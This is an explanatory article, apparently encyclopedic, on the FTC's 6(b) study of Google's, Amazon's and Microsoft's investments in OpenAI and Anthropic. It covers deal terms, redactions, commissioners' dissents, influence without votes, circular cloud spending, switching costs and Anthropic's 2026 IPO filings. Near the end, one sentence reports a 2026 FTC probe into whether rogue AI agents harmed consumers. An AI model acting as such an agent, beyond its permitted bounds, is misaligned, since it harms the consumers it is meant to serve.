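# The FTC's 6(b) inquiry into the AI investments of Google, Amazon and Microsoft

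## The orders, the evidence and the limits of the study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into three partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The three investors are also the world's largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and AI developers need enormous amounts of it to train and run their models. So each investor was also a supplier to the company it had invested in and, because it trains its own models, a possible competitor.

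A year later, the FTC's Office of Technology set out what it had learned in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), or "the staff report". The staff report describes the terms of the deals and names three "areas to watch": access to chips and skilled staff, the cost to an AI developer of changing cloud provider, and the sensitive information that cloud providers receive from their partners. It takes no position on whether any company broke the law, and it withholds or anonymises much of what the staff knew.

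### What a 6(b) study is

The inquiry takes its name from Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission order a company to file special reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. The company must comply. The Commission does not need to suspect a particular violation, and it has used the power for wide-ranging studies of how an industry works, including studies of the tobacco industry that have gone on for decades.

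In a 6(b) study the FTC accuses no one and imposes no remedy, so the report can neither clear Google nor find that it broke the law. A merger review, by contrast, concerns a single transaction. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing certain large mergers and acquisitions, and the government can then go to court to stop the deal. In an antitrust lawsuit, the agency must prove that a company broke a particular law, usually by first defining the market in which the harm took place. The staff who wrote the 6(b) report said in a footnote that they used the word "market" in its everyday sense and were not defining one for antitrust purposes.

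Still, the FTC noted when it launched the inquiry that findings from such orders can inform future action. It has also used studies to examine deals that avoid merger review. In a study published in 2021, it counted 616 transactions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft that the companies did not have to report in advance, 94 of them above the usual size threshold. The AI partnerships raised a related concern, because an investor can obtain money, information and influence from a developer without buying it.

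### The three partnerships

The staff began with public information. The first table in their report gives one investment figure for each partnership, and the footnotes show how they arrived at it.

| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Make-up of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | $13 billion in commitments by September 2024, plus a reported $750 million in October 2024 |
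| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | A first $4 billion, plus a further $4 billion in November 2024 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | $550 million earlier in 2023, plus up to $2 billion that Google agreed to in October 2023 |

These sums combine money paid with money promised. The Google figure depends on an amount stated as "up to" and is long out of date. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 share-offering filing and found $30 billion of Google funding that Google can tie to revenue targets, nearly twelve times the amount in the table.

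AI developers take so much money from cloud providers mostly because they need chips. Training a large model means running a vast number of calculations in parallel on specialised hardware, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more of the same hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and expected the figure to rise towards $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The chips also need data centres, fast networks and cooling. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $13 billion for a single quarter of 2024, most of it on technical infrastructure. A young company cannot build on that scale quickly, so it rents. According to the FTC staff, Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not sell the AI chips they designed, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and offered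 them only through their own clouds.

### The orders and the answers

The FTC announced the orders on 25 January 2024, after a 3-0 vote of the commissioners. They went to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and each company had 45 days from receipt to respond. The orders contained five requests, which lawyers call specifications:

1. All agreements behind the investment or partnership, side letters included, with an explanation of each strategic reason for it.
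2. The company's dealings with its partner and its influence over it: decisions on product launches, prices, access and hiring, the dates and subjects of regular meetings, and any board seats or oversight rights.
3. Analyses for senior management of the deal's effects, among them its effects on competition and on the company's own market position.
4. Papers for senior management, from 1 January 2022 onwards, on exclusivity, privileged access, limits on the partner's freedom to set prices or terms, competition in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply other customers.
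5. Whatever the company had given to any other government, foreign ones included, in an inquiry into the same matters.

The third and fourth requests cover documents that employees wrote for their own executives, before they had a regulator to persuade. The documents are therefore good evidence of what a company hoped to gain from a deal, but much weaker evidence of how the deal affected anyone else. The agency sent no orders to rival AI developers, smaller cloud companies or cloud customers, and the staff conceded that measuring the effect on competition would require information from such outsiders.

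The five companies supplied information through September 2024, and the staff added public information up to January 2025. The table of investments therefore includes Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic, which Amazon announced two months after the confidential record closed. The confidential documents cover only the earlier, smaller deal between the two companies.

The Commission voted 5-0 to let the staff publish, and the FTC released the report on 17 January 2025.

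### How to read a redacted report

Section 6(f) of the same law allows the Commission to publish some of what it collects when that serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The staff therefore merged findings across companies, left out names and blacked out words, figures and sometimes whole sentences. As a result, readers have to check the wording closely to tell which findings apply to Google.

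Even the section headings can mislead. They begin "The partnerships provide...", as if each term applied to all three deals, but according to a footnote in the summary, it may not. "At least one partnership" could mean one, two or all three deals, with no indication of which, so it can't be read as a finding about Google. "Multiple partnerships" is slightly more informative. Anthropic is a party to two of the three deals, so anything true of two deals is true of at least one of Anthropic's, though that one may be its deal with Amazon. "At least one respondent" is vaguer still, because two of the five respondents are AI developers, so the respondent may not be a cloud provider.

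Redactions make it hard to tell which company wrote one of the internal documents. In a passage that the FTC's technology staff quoted in a blog post, a cloud provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." The writer also expected the partnership to improve the company's "silicon, networks, systems software, and data center infrastructure" against tough competition from a rival whose name the staff blacked out. The reference to silicon could fit any of the three companies. Google is well known for its TPUs, Amazon designs its own Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Microsoft was developing a chip called Maia. All three also build data centres and compete with one another, so the quotation shows only that one of them saw its partnership this way.

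The FTC staff attributed only a few facts to Google and Anthropic by name, and took them from press reports, company statements and other public material. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic and held non-voting shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but generally no vote. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. A footnote cites Google's instructions for using Claude on Vertex AI, Google's cloud marketplace for models from several developers. The staff also recorded that France's competition authority had included Google's investment in a broader inquiry in February 2024, and that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had opened an investigation of the partnership in October 2024 and then closed it.

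A few statements apply to all three deals, including Google's. For instance, the staff cited press reports that all three partnerships involved sharing revenue. Such statements are more useful to a reader interested in Google than the more vivid anonymous quotations.

### What the commissioners disagreed about

The vote was unanimous, but the commissioners disagreed over Section 5 of the report, in which the staff discuss areas to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He dissented from Section 5, which he regarded as speculation, and advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism." The study had taken less than a year and covered three partnerships among five companies. Ferguson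 accepted that speed may have been the right choice in such a fast-moving industry, but he thought it ruled out broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships.

He and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined each other's statements. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) praised the report for giving a more detailed picture of the deals than the public had before, and considered the large role of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products to be beyond doubt. She too rejected its Section 5. She then proposed a later study of whether contracts between these companies might contain terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. This amounts to another area to watch, and the staff's evidence supports it less than it supports the ones she dissented from.

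Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry and when it published the results, drew the strongest conclusion. She said in its press release that the report showed how partnerships by big technology firms "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs," and expose sensitive information in ways that undermine fair competition.

Her staff were more guarded. They wrote on the cover that the report reflects no assessment of whether anyone had acted illegally, and on the first page that it is "not a formal legal or economic analysis". At the start of Section 5, they wrote that the partnerships' effect on competition was outside the report's scope, and they qualified nearly every claim in that section with "could" or "might". They wrote that whether a given term raises a competition problem depends on what substitutes exist and on conditions among cloud providers and AI developers,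 neither of which they had studied in full.

Ferguson is right about the limits of the evidence. A contract can show that a developer has tied itself to one cloud provider, but not that a start-up somewhere else went without chips as a result, and Khan's summary omits the conditions her staff attached to such claims. But Ferguson goes too far in advising readers to skip the section. It contains documents that appear nowhere else in the report, including one from 2023 in which a cloud provider admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The section also contains staff speculation, but the company's statement about its own capacity is a fact. Some of the reasoning also hardly depends on the size of the sample. If a developer has promised to spend billions with one provider, moving elsewhere costs it something, whatever other companies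 have agreed.

Khan is more persuasive on timing, because the staff wanted to inform policy while the deals were still taking shape, and a full market study might have been finished only years afterward. The dissenters were not defending the cloud providers. Ferguson wrote in the same statement that the Commission must stop large incumbents from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI innovators, which is close to Khan's concern. He and Khan differed mainly over how much evidence an agency should have before it publishes a hypothesis.

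### After the report

Three days after publication, the new president, Donald Trump, replaced Khan with Ferguson as chairman. *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025), written that same week, treats the report and the incoming majority's statements together as a guide to future antitrust enforcement in AI. In their blog post, the FTC's technologists listed six open questions, including how cloud providers pass information between their AI, investment and cloud divisions, and how they might steer customers from their partners' models to their own.

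It is harder to establish whether the agency took up any of those questions or opened a case on one of the three partnerships. The FTC generally keeps an investigation confidential until it files a complaint or a company discloses the investigation, so a lack of public news would prove little.

A more recent and more prominent FTC investigation concerns consumer harm. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic were also part of the 2024 inquiry, so the two investigations are easy to confuse. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the agency would ask whether the companies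 had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and probably whether rogue AI agents had harmed consumers.

The agency also used a different legal instrument in October, when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena for investigating possible violations. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that these concerned consumer protection (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes a 50-page demand to each company for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither article describes the demands as covering Google's shares in Anthropic or Anthropic's cloud contracts.

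## Equity stakes and influence without votes

By early 2025 Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights. Whether it still had influence depends on the other terms of its investment, because a stake in an AI developer can include several rights that lawyers negotiate separately.

### What a stake can include

An investor's most familiar right is a share in the company's value, which pays off when the company becomes worth more. A share in revenue gives the investor part of what customers pay, even in a year when the company loses money. A vote lets the investor help choose directors and approve or reject major decisions. A contract can also require managers to consult or notify an investor before they make certain decisions, even if the investor has no vote.

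FTC staff found that the three partnerships combined these rights in different ways. All three cloud providers stood to gain if their partner became more valuable. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The legal form of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI was not public, but according to press reports, OpenAI would allocate at most $92 billion in profit to Microsoft.

The staff cited press reports that all three deals included revenue sharing, and that it covered sales through the developer's own API, which businesses pay the developer directly to use its models through. If the reports were right about Google, it would earn money even from customers who avoided its cloud. The staff's confidential documents confirmed revenue sharing only in "multiple partnerships", which may not include Google's.

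At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The FTC staff added that investors differ in how much they use such rights, and that the rights differ in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations. These findings don't name the companies, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already reported in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google may consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues".

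The staff also looked at whether a cloud provider might buy its partner outright. Some of the companies recognised the possibility in internal documents, and others were less receptive to it. The staff wrote in their summary that the partnerships "leave open the possibility" of a full acquisition. This is a weak finding, because the same is true of almost any investment unless the contract forbids an acquisition. Google's contract came close to forbidding one by capping its stake at 15%.

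### Parity clauses

A cloud provider can also gain some control over a developer through the terms on which it sells the developer's models. A parity clause requires the developer to give the provider models or features as good as those it offers elsewhere, and just as early. One provider's "core ask" was that models and updates be released on its cloud at the same time as elsewhere. It also sought equal features, support, pricing and marketing, and equal pay for the developer's salespeople when they sold through its cloud.

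FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the clause effectively applied to the developer's own API. If the developer has a new model ready on Monday but the cloud provider needs two more weeks to prepare its servers, the developer must hold the model back or help the provider finish sooner. It also cannot reserve a substantially better model for people who buy from it directly. The developer and the provider compete for the same customers, who can use the same model through either of them. The clause therefore prevents the developer from using one of its best means of attracting customers, which is to offer an earlier or better model.

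Under a parity clause, the developer still decides what to build and when to release it, but must release it everywhere at the same time. Many developers would do that anyway. Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and Google made it available to US customers on Vertex AI the same month. A parity clause could explain that timing, but so could an ordinary wish to sell through every channel. The FTC staff did not say which partnership has the clause, so it may not be Google's.

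If Anthropic has agreed to such a clause with any provider, the clause matters more now than when the staff wrote their report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

### Google's holding from 2022 to the listing

Google had rights at Anthropic before the public knew that it had invested. It signed the first version of a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main contracts, in October 2022. Fortune (2023) and other outlets reported a $300 million stake the following February. The CMA learned of the letter's terms only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic. In August 2024, the companies signed the latest version that the CMA saw. The consultation right comes from this letter, but the CMA removed the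 list of business issues it covers, along with two further rights, from the published decision.

The size of Google's stake in Anthropic became public in March 2025, when the New York Times obtained court papers from the US government's search-monopoly case against Google. According to Data Center Dynamics, the papers showed that Google had invested more than $3 billion for its 14% and was due to put in another $750 million that September as convertible debt, a loan that can turn into shares. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates the 15% ceiling on the stake to a confidential 2023 agreement. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still put the stake at roughly 14%, which would have been worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion.

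Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell stock to the public, divides the company's ordinary stock into Class A and Class N. Class A shares have one vote each. Class N shares have the same claim on the company's value but no vote except where the law requires one. The holders of Class N are "primarily strategic business partners", including Google and Amazon. If Google sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally becomes Class A, so the buyer gets the vote that Google lacked. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later, keeps these terms.

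Voting rights would be of limited use to Google. If its Anthropic shares carried votes, they would probably make up less than a tenth of the total. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

The filing also disclosed that Google could buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares at the public offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that any purchase would reduce what Anthropic could draw from a separate financing agreement. Anthropic has since listed, raising a record $81.3 billion before the banks running the sale took up their option on more shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).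 On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering at $83 a share, together with a private sale of stock. The private sale came to about 313 million Class N shares, or $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

Google exercised its option and bought about $10 billion of Anthropic stock, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus. In exchange for this immediate cash, the conditional financing that Anthropic could still request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. The $20 billion is less than the $30 billion of Google funding that Rijo found in the October exhibits. Either the two figures measure different things or Anthropic had already drawn on some of the money.

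EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that Anthropic projected Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the sale and Google 13.7%. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, so the final percentages were probably a little lower. Amazon's projected stake appears to conflict with a clause Rijo found that caps it at 12%. The cap may count shares on a different basis from the projection, or cover only shares that Amazon acquires in a certain way. Until that is clear, neither percentage reliably shows how much more of Anthropic Amazon may buy.

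### How an investor without votes could have influence

The case for influence without votes can be set out in four premises:

1. The investor supplies something that the developer needs and cannot easily replace.
2. The investor can withhold it, or attach conditions to it, if it dislikes what the developer is doing.
3. The investor hears about important decisions early enough to object.
4. The developer's managers take this into account and decide differently as a result.

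The CMA examined much the same issue in 2024, because it could review the partnership as a merger only if Google had "material influence" over Anthropic. This is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises, and it means that an investor can materially affect a company's commercial policy. The CMA considered the whole relationship, including supply contracts, and concluded that Google did not have material influence.

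It found that Anthropic had structured its business to avoid depending on one supplier. In 2023 Amazon was its primary cloud provider. Anthropic also sold its models both through Amazon's Bedrock and directly to customers, and it had raised money from a range of investors. The law firm Weil saw the non-exclusive supply and distribution contracts as central to the outcome. Yet Thurrott reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups. Brown had an incentive to stress the damage because Anthropic stood to lose from a forced break, and losing an investor and supplier altogether is worse than falling out with one. Still, his statement suggests that Google would be hard to replace.

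Anthropic now gets far more of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, of which Google's is only one. But it is much less short of money. Zinner cites the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the public and private share sales. Anthropic's reliance on Google's chips depends instead on its cloud contracts.

Google's power to withhold support looks stronger now than in 2024, when the CMA found nothing in the computing, distribution or funding agreements that gave Google material influence, such as a requirement that Google consent to certain actions. Google can now tie funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the 2026 exhibits. This puts pressure on Anthropic to grow. But if the companies fixed the targets in advance, Google cannot use them to punish a product launch it dislikes, as long as Anthropic still meets them. Google would have more leverage if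 it could change or waive the targets at will.

The premise about early knowledge fits Google best because of its consultation right. Even so, Google had less access than Microsoft once had at OpenAI, where Microsoft held an observer seat on the board. A board observer can listen to the directors' discussions without voting, and so may hear about matters it would not have thought to raise. An investor with a right to consult depends more on what managers choose to tell it. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, under antitrust scrutiny, but a company spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. The two companies had earlier had a closer link through Reid Hoffman, who sat on both boards for more than three years, until 2023.

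The hardest point to establish is whether Anthropic's managers actually give way to Google. The CMA read many internal documents from both companies and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. The companies were in frequent contact, mostly over technical matters. The CMA also gave weight to the fact that other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar consultation rights.

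Amazon's stake in Anthropic can help protect the company from Google's influence when the two investors want different things, for example when each wants Anthropic to run more work on its own cloud. It would do little where their interests align, and both benefit when customers use Claude through a cloud marketplace instead of buying it from Anthropic. The most likely form of influence may also not appear in documents, because a manager who expects Google to object may drop an idea without writing it down. The CMA's guidance allows it to consider whether a company avoids certain strategies for fear of conflict with an investor.

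The 2024 evidence shows that Google could make its views known to Anthropic, but not that it could get Anthropic to act on them. The conditional funding makes influence more plausible today, but nobody has publicly identified a decision that Anthropic changed to suit Google.

### From a forced sale to no duty to report

The CMA announced its decision on 19 November 2024, less than four weeks after it formally opened the case. Because it found no material influence, it had no merger to review and did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It limited the ruling to the partnership "in its current form", so it could review it again if the terms change. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the outcome and described itself as an independent company.

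American officials had a more direct way to act on Google's holding after a federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. The ruling allowed the Justice Department and a group of states to propose remedies, and that November they asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments and to bar it from making new ones. They dropped the proposal on 7 March 2025, writing in the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that evidence gathered for the case had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." They remained worried about Google's "potential to use its sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies" and asked instead for advance notice of its deals.

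The law firm Mintz (2025) saw the retreat as the first concrete sign that the Trump administration would police AI less closely than its predecessor. The change of government may well have mattered, but the department still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, so it had hardly become lenient towards the company. Brown's warning could also have changed the department's mind about the AI investments.

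The revised proposal would have required Google to give 30 days' notice before buying any interest in a company that controlled a generative AI product. This would have included deals below the ordinary merger reporting threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025.

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, Judge Amit Mehta rejected even a duty to report investments. He reasoned that it had no connection to the violation, because Google had broken the law through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and the case had involved no unlawful acquisition or joint venture. Mehta did not need to decide whether Google's money gave it influence over Anthropic. He left Google free to keep its shares, and fourteen months later it bought about $10 billion more.

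## Cloud-spending commitments and the cost of switching

Some of the money Google invests in Anthropic comes back to Google, because Anthropic rents computing power from Google's cloud. The FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which a cloud provider invests in an AI developer and the developer commits much of the money to that provider's services. Such arrangements can reduce what the investor stands to lose and make it expensive for the developer to move its work to another cloud.

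### The original commitments

The staff took the size of each commitment from press reports and company statements.

| Partnership | Developer's reported spending commitment |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment that followed Amazon's second $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | At least $3 billion |

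Anthropic committed to spend $3 billion with Google, more than Google's reported investment of $2.55 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent the entire investment with Google, it would have needed another $450 million from customers or other investors. The burden also depends on how long Anthropic had to spend the money, which the FTC staff did not report. Its first commitment to Amazon was $4 billion over five years, an average of $800 million a year.

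At least one company that received the FTC's orders had claimed publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, because one team decided to invest and another negotiated the spending. That may well be accurate, but the executives above both teams could still have weighed the two contracts together. In an internal document, one cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. The FTC staff concluded that more than one of the companies may have seen the investment and the cloud spending as linked.

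Later deals make the link between investment and cloud spending easier to see. Anthropic signed its current cloud contract with Google in March 2026 and the one with Amazon in April, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic shares that same March, and Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion that same April, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion, in November 2025, together with a $30 billion commitment by Anthropic to Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

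Amazon's terms come close to proving that it insisted on a cloud contract, though matching dates alone don't prove that any investor did. Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, and Zinner found that each step depends on computing-capacity milestones in the two companies' commercial agreements. Google's further funding also depends on computing, but through agreements with third parties, so its terms don't directly reward Anthropic for using Google's cloud.

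### A worked example

How much does circular spending save an investor? Suppose the investor puts in *I*, receives *S* in cloud payments, and bears a cost of *c* for each dollar of service it provides. Its net outlay is:

*I* − *S* + *cS* = *I* − *S*(1 − *c*)

This illustration uses the reported sums for Google and Anthropic, an investment (*I*) of $2.55 billion and cloud spending (*S*) of $3 billion. Google does not publish what it costs to serve Anthropic, so the cost (*c*) is assumed to be 60 cents per dollar of cloud spending. Google earns $1.2 billion on the cloud contract, which reduces its net outlay to $1.35 billion. If Anthropic then failed and its shares became worthless, Google's loss would be about half the headline investment.

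The result holds only if Anthropic buys computing from Google solely because Google invested. If Anthropic would have bought the same computing anyway, Google would have earned the $1.2 billion without investing, so the investment cost it $2.55 billion. If Anthropic would have bought half of it anyway, the investment cost Google $1.95 billion.

Discounts also reduce the saving. With 25% off, Anthropic's $3 billion buys computing with a list price of $4 billion, which costs Google $2.4 billion to provide. Google earns $600 million, and its net outlay rises to $1.95 billion. The FTC staff found that some discounts in the partnerships were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. But advertised discounts vary widely. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI machines for a three-year commitment, while an industry guide considered 6% reasonable for a customer spending $1 million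 a year with Amazon. The staff had no data on privately negotiated discounts outside the partnerships, so they could not tell whether the partners paid less than other very large customers.

The net cost of the investment depends most on how scarce chips were. If Google could have rented the same chips to someone else for $3 billion, the commitment brought it no extra income, and its net outlay is again $2.55 billion. If other customers would have paid the full $4 billion list price, Google gave up $1 billion by serving Anthropic at a discount, and the investment effectively cost it $3.55 billion. Chips were scarce in these years, and one provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of them.

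The scarcity of computing capacity also benefits the investor. In another internal document, a cloud provider reasoned that its partner's commitment carried little risk because the provider could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner defaulted. That reasoning holds if the partner fails for its own reasons, but if it fails because demand for AI has collapsed, the provider will struggle to find customers for the spare capacity.

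The staff had good reason to write only that investors "may" have aimed to reduce their losses through circular spending. The formula shows how investors could save money this way, but the amount depends on costs, discounts and alternative customers, and that information is not public.

### What makes it expensive to leave

A switching cost is anything a developer must pay, rewrite or give up to move work to another cloud. Contractual switching costs come from the terms of a deal, and technical ones from the design of the software and hardware.

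Minimum spending is the most straightforward contractual cost of switching. Suppose a developer has promised Google $1 billion this year and has used $700 million of computing. The next $300 million of work on Google's cloud costs it nothing extra. If a rival offers to do that work for half the price, the developer still pays $150 million more than if it had stayed. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to meet its Google commitment, with TPUs or other services that count towards it, before comparing prices elsewhere. Once it has reached the minimum, Google has to compete on price again, so a minimum helps Google keep a developer's existing work more than it helps Google win additional work.

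Exclusivity is stricter than a spending commitment because it forbids the developer to use another provider even if it is willing to pay for both. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Google had no such arrangement with Anthropic, which also worked with Amazon from 2023. OpenAI can now use other providers too. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists OpenAI contracts with Amazon and Oracle, including one with Oracle worth about $300 billion. But OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Azure as part of its restructuring in October 2025.

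Cloud providers may also charge customers for moving data out. Companies raised concerns about these fees when the FTC asked for comments on cloud computing in 2023, and the staff listed them as another possible cost of leaving. For an AI developer, they are probably minor. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 60 terabytes, which would cost $3,000 to move at an assumed fee of five cents per gigabyte. Images, video and customer records take up far more room, but moving even 100 petabytes would cost $5 million at that rate, which is unlikely to be enough to keep Anthropic on Google's cloud.

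Software is a more serious obstacle. Code that works directly with AI chips often works on only one kind. Nvidia's CUDA software runs only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron runs only on Amazon's. The staff gave no such example for TPUs, but a developer that has tuned its code closely to TPU hardware would face the same problem. To switch, it would have to rewrite that code for a different chip, test it and make it fast again while competitors keep releasing models.

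Switching clouds was harder for developers that used chips available from only one cloud. Several clouds offer Nvidia chips, so a developer can switch between them and keep most of its chip-specific code. When the FTC staff wrote their report, a developer that relied on TPUs could not leave its cloud without also changing chips.

The staff timed only one switch, OpenAI's move to Azure. Microsoft announced in July 2019 that OpenAI would move its services there. In December 2020, 17 months later, an OpenAI employee changed the public code for GPT-2, an early language model, and labelled the change "move to azure". The staff took this as a sign that the migration was still under way.

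The GPT-2 code is weak evidence that the migration took 17 months, because it dated from before the partnership and a company may leave old public code until last. Microsoft had already announced in May 2020 that it had built a supercomputer on Azure exclusively for OpenAI, so at least some important work had probably moved well before December. The staff also had no figures for the engineers' time or the work OpenAI delayed. The case suggests that parts of a migration can take more than a year, even when the new provider is eager to help. We can learn little from it about a move away from TPUs, which could involve both a new cloud and a new kind of chip.

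### TPUs outside Google's cloud

Anthropic has greatly increased its use of TPUs since the staff published their report. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to one million of them, worth tens of billions of dollars, and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). In Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, the head of Google's cloud business said Anthropic made the decision because its teams had found TPUs good value for several years. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for multiple gigawatts more, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

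By then, Google's cloud was no longer the only way to get TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a roughly $36 billion debt deal, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for a special-purpose company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The chips reportedly go to data centres in several US states. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

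Anthropic has also committed to further TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031 at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner found that Google is only one of the suppliers. The staff's description of TPUs as available only through Google's cloud is therefore out of date, at least for a customer of Anthropic's size. A small developer is unlikely to be able to borrow the tens of billions of dollars needed to get TPUs outside the cloud.

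Code written for TPUs can now run in a data centre that Google does not operate. This makes it easier for Anthropic to leave Google's cloud, but does much less to help it stop using TPUs, which Google still designs.

Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic are more circular than anything the staff described. Rijo examined a $42 billion agreement under which Broadcom accepts notes, a form of debt, in place of the quarterly rent Anthropic owes for chips. Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. Google's investment, by contrast, gives Anthropic cash that it can spend on salaries or with another cloud provider.

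### Anthropic's present contracts

Anthropic's October 2026 share-offering filing put its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $269 billion. A week later, an amendment raised Google's share from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Sean listed the new figures and calculated each commitment's average over its term.

| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
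|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | About $34 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If it spends less than it committed to with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three contracts if the provider commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft never delivers.

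Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) had earlier cited a report in The Information that put the commitment to Google much higher, at $200 billion over five years. That figure may include some of the additional TPU capacity, but it is unclear from the filing whether the two numbers cover the same agreements.

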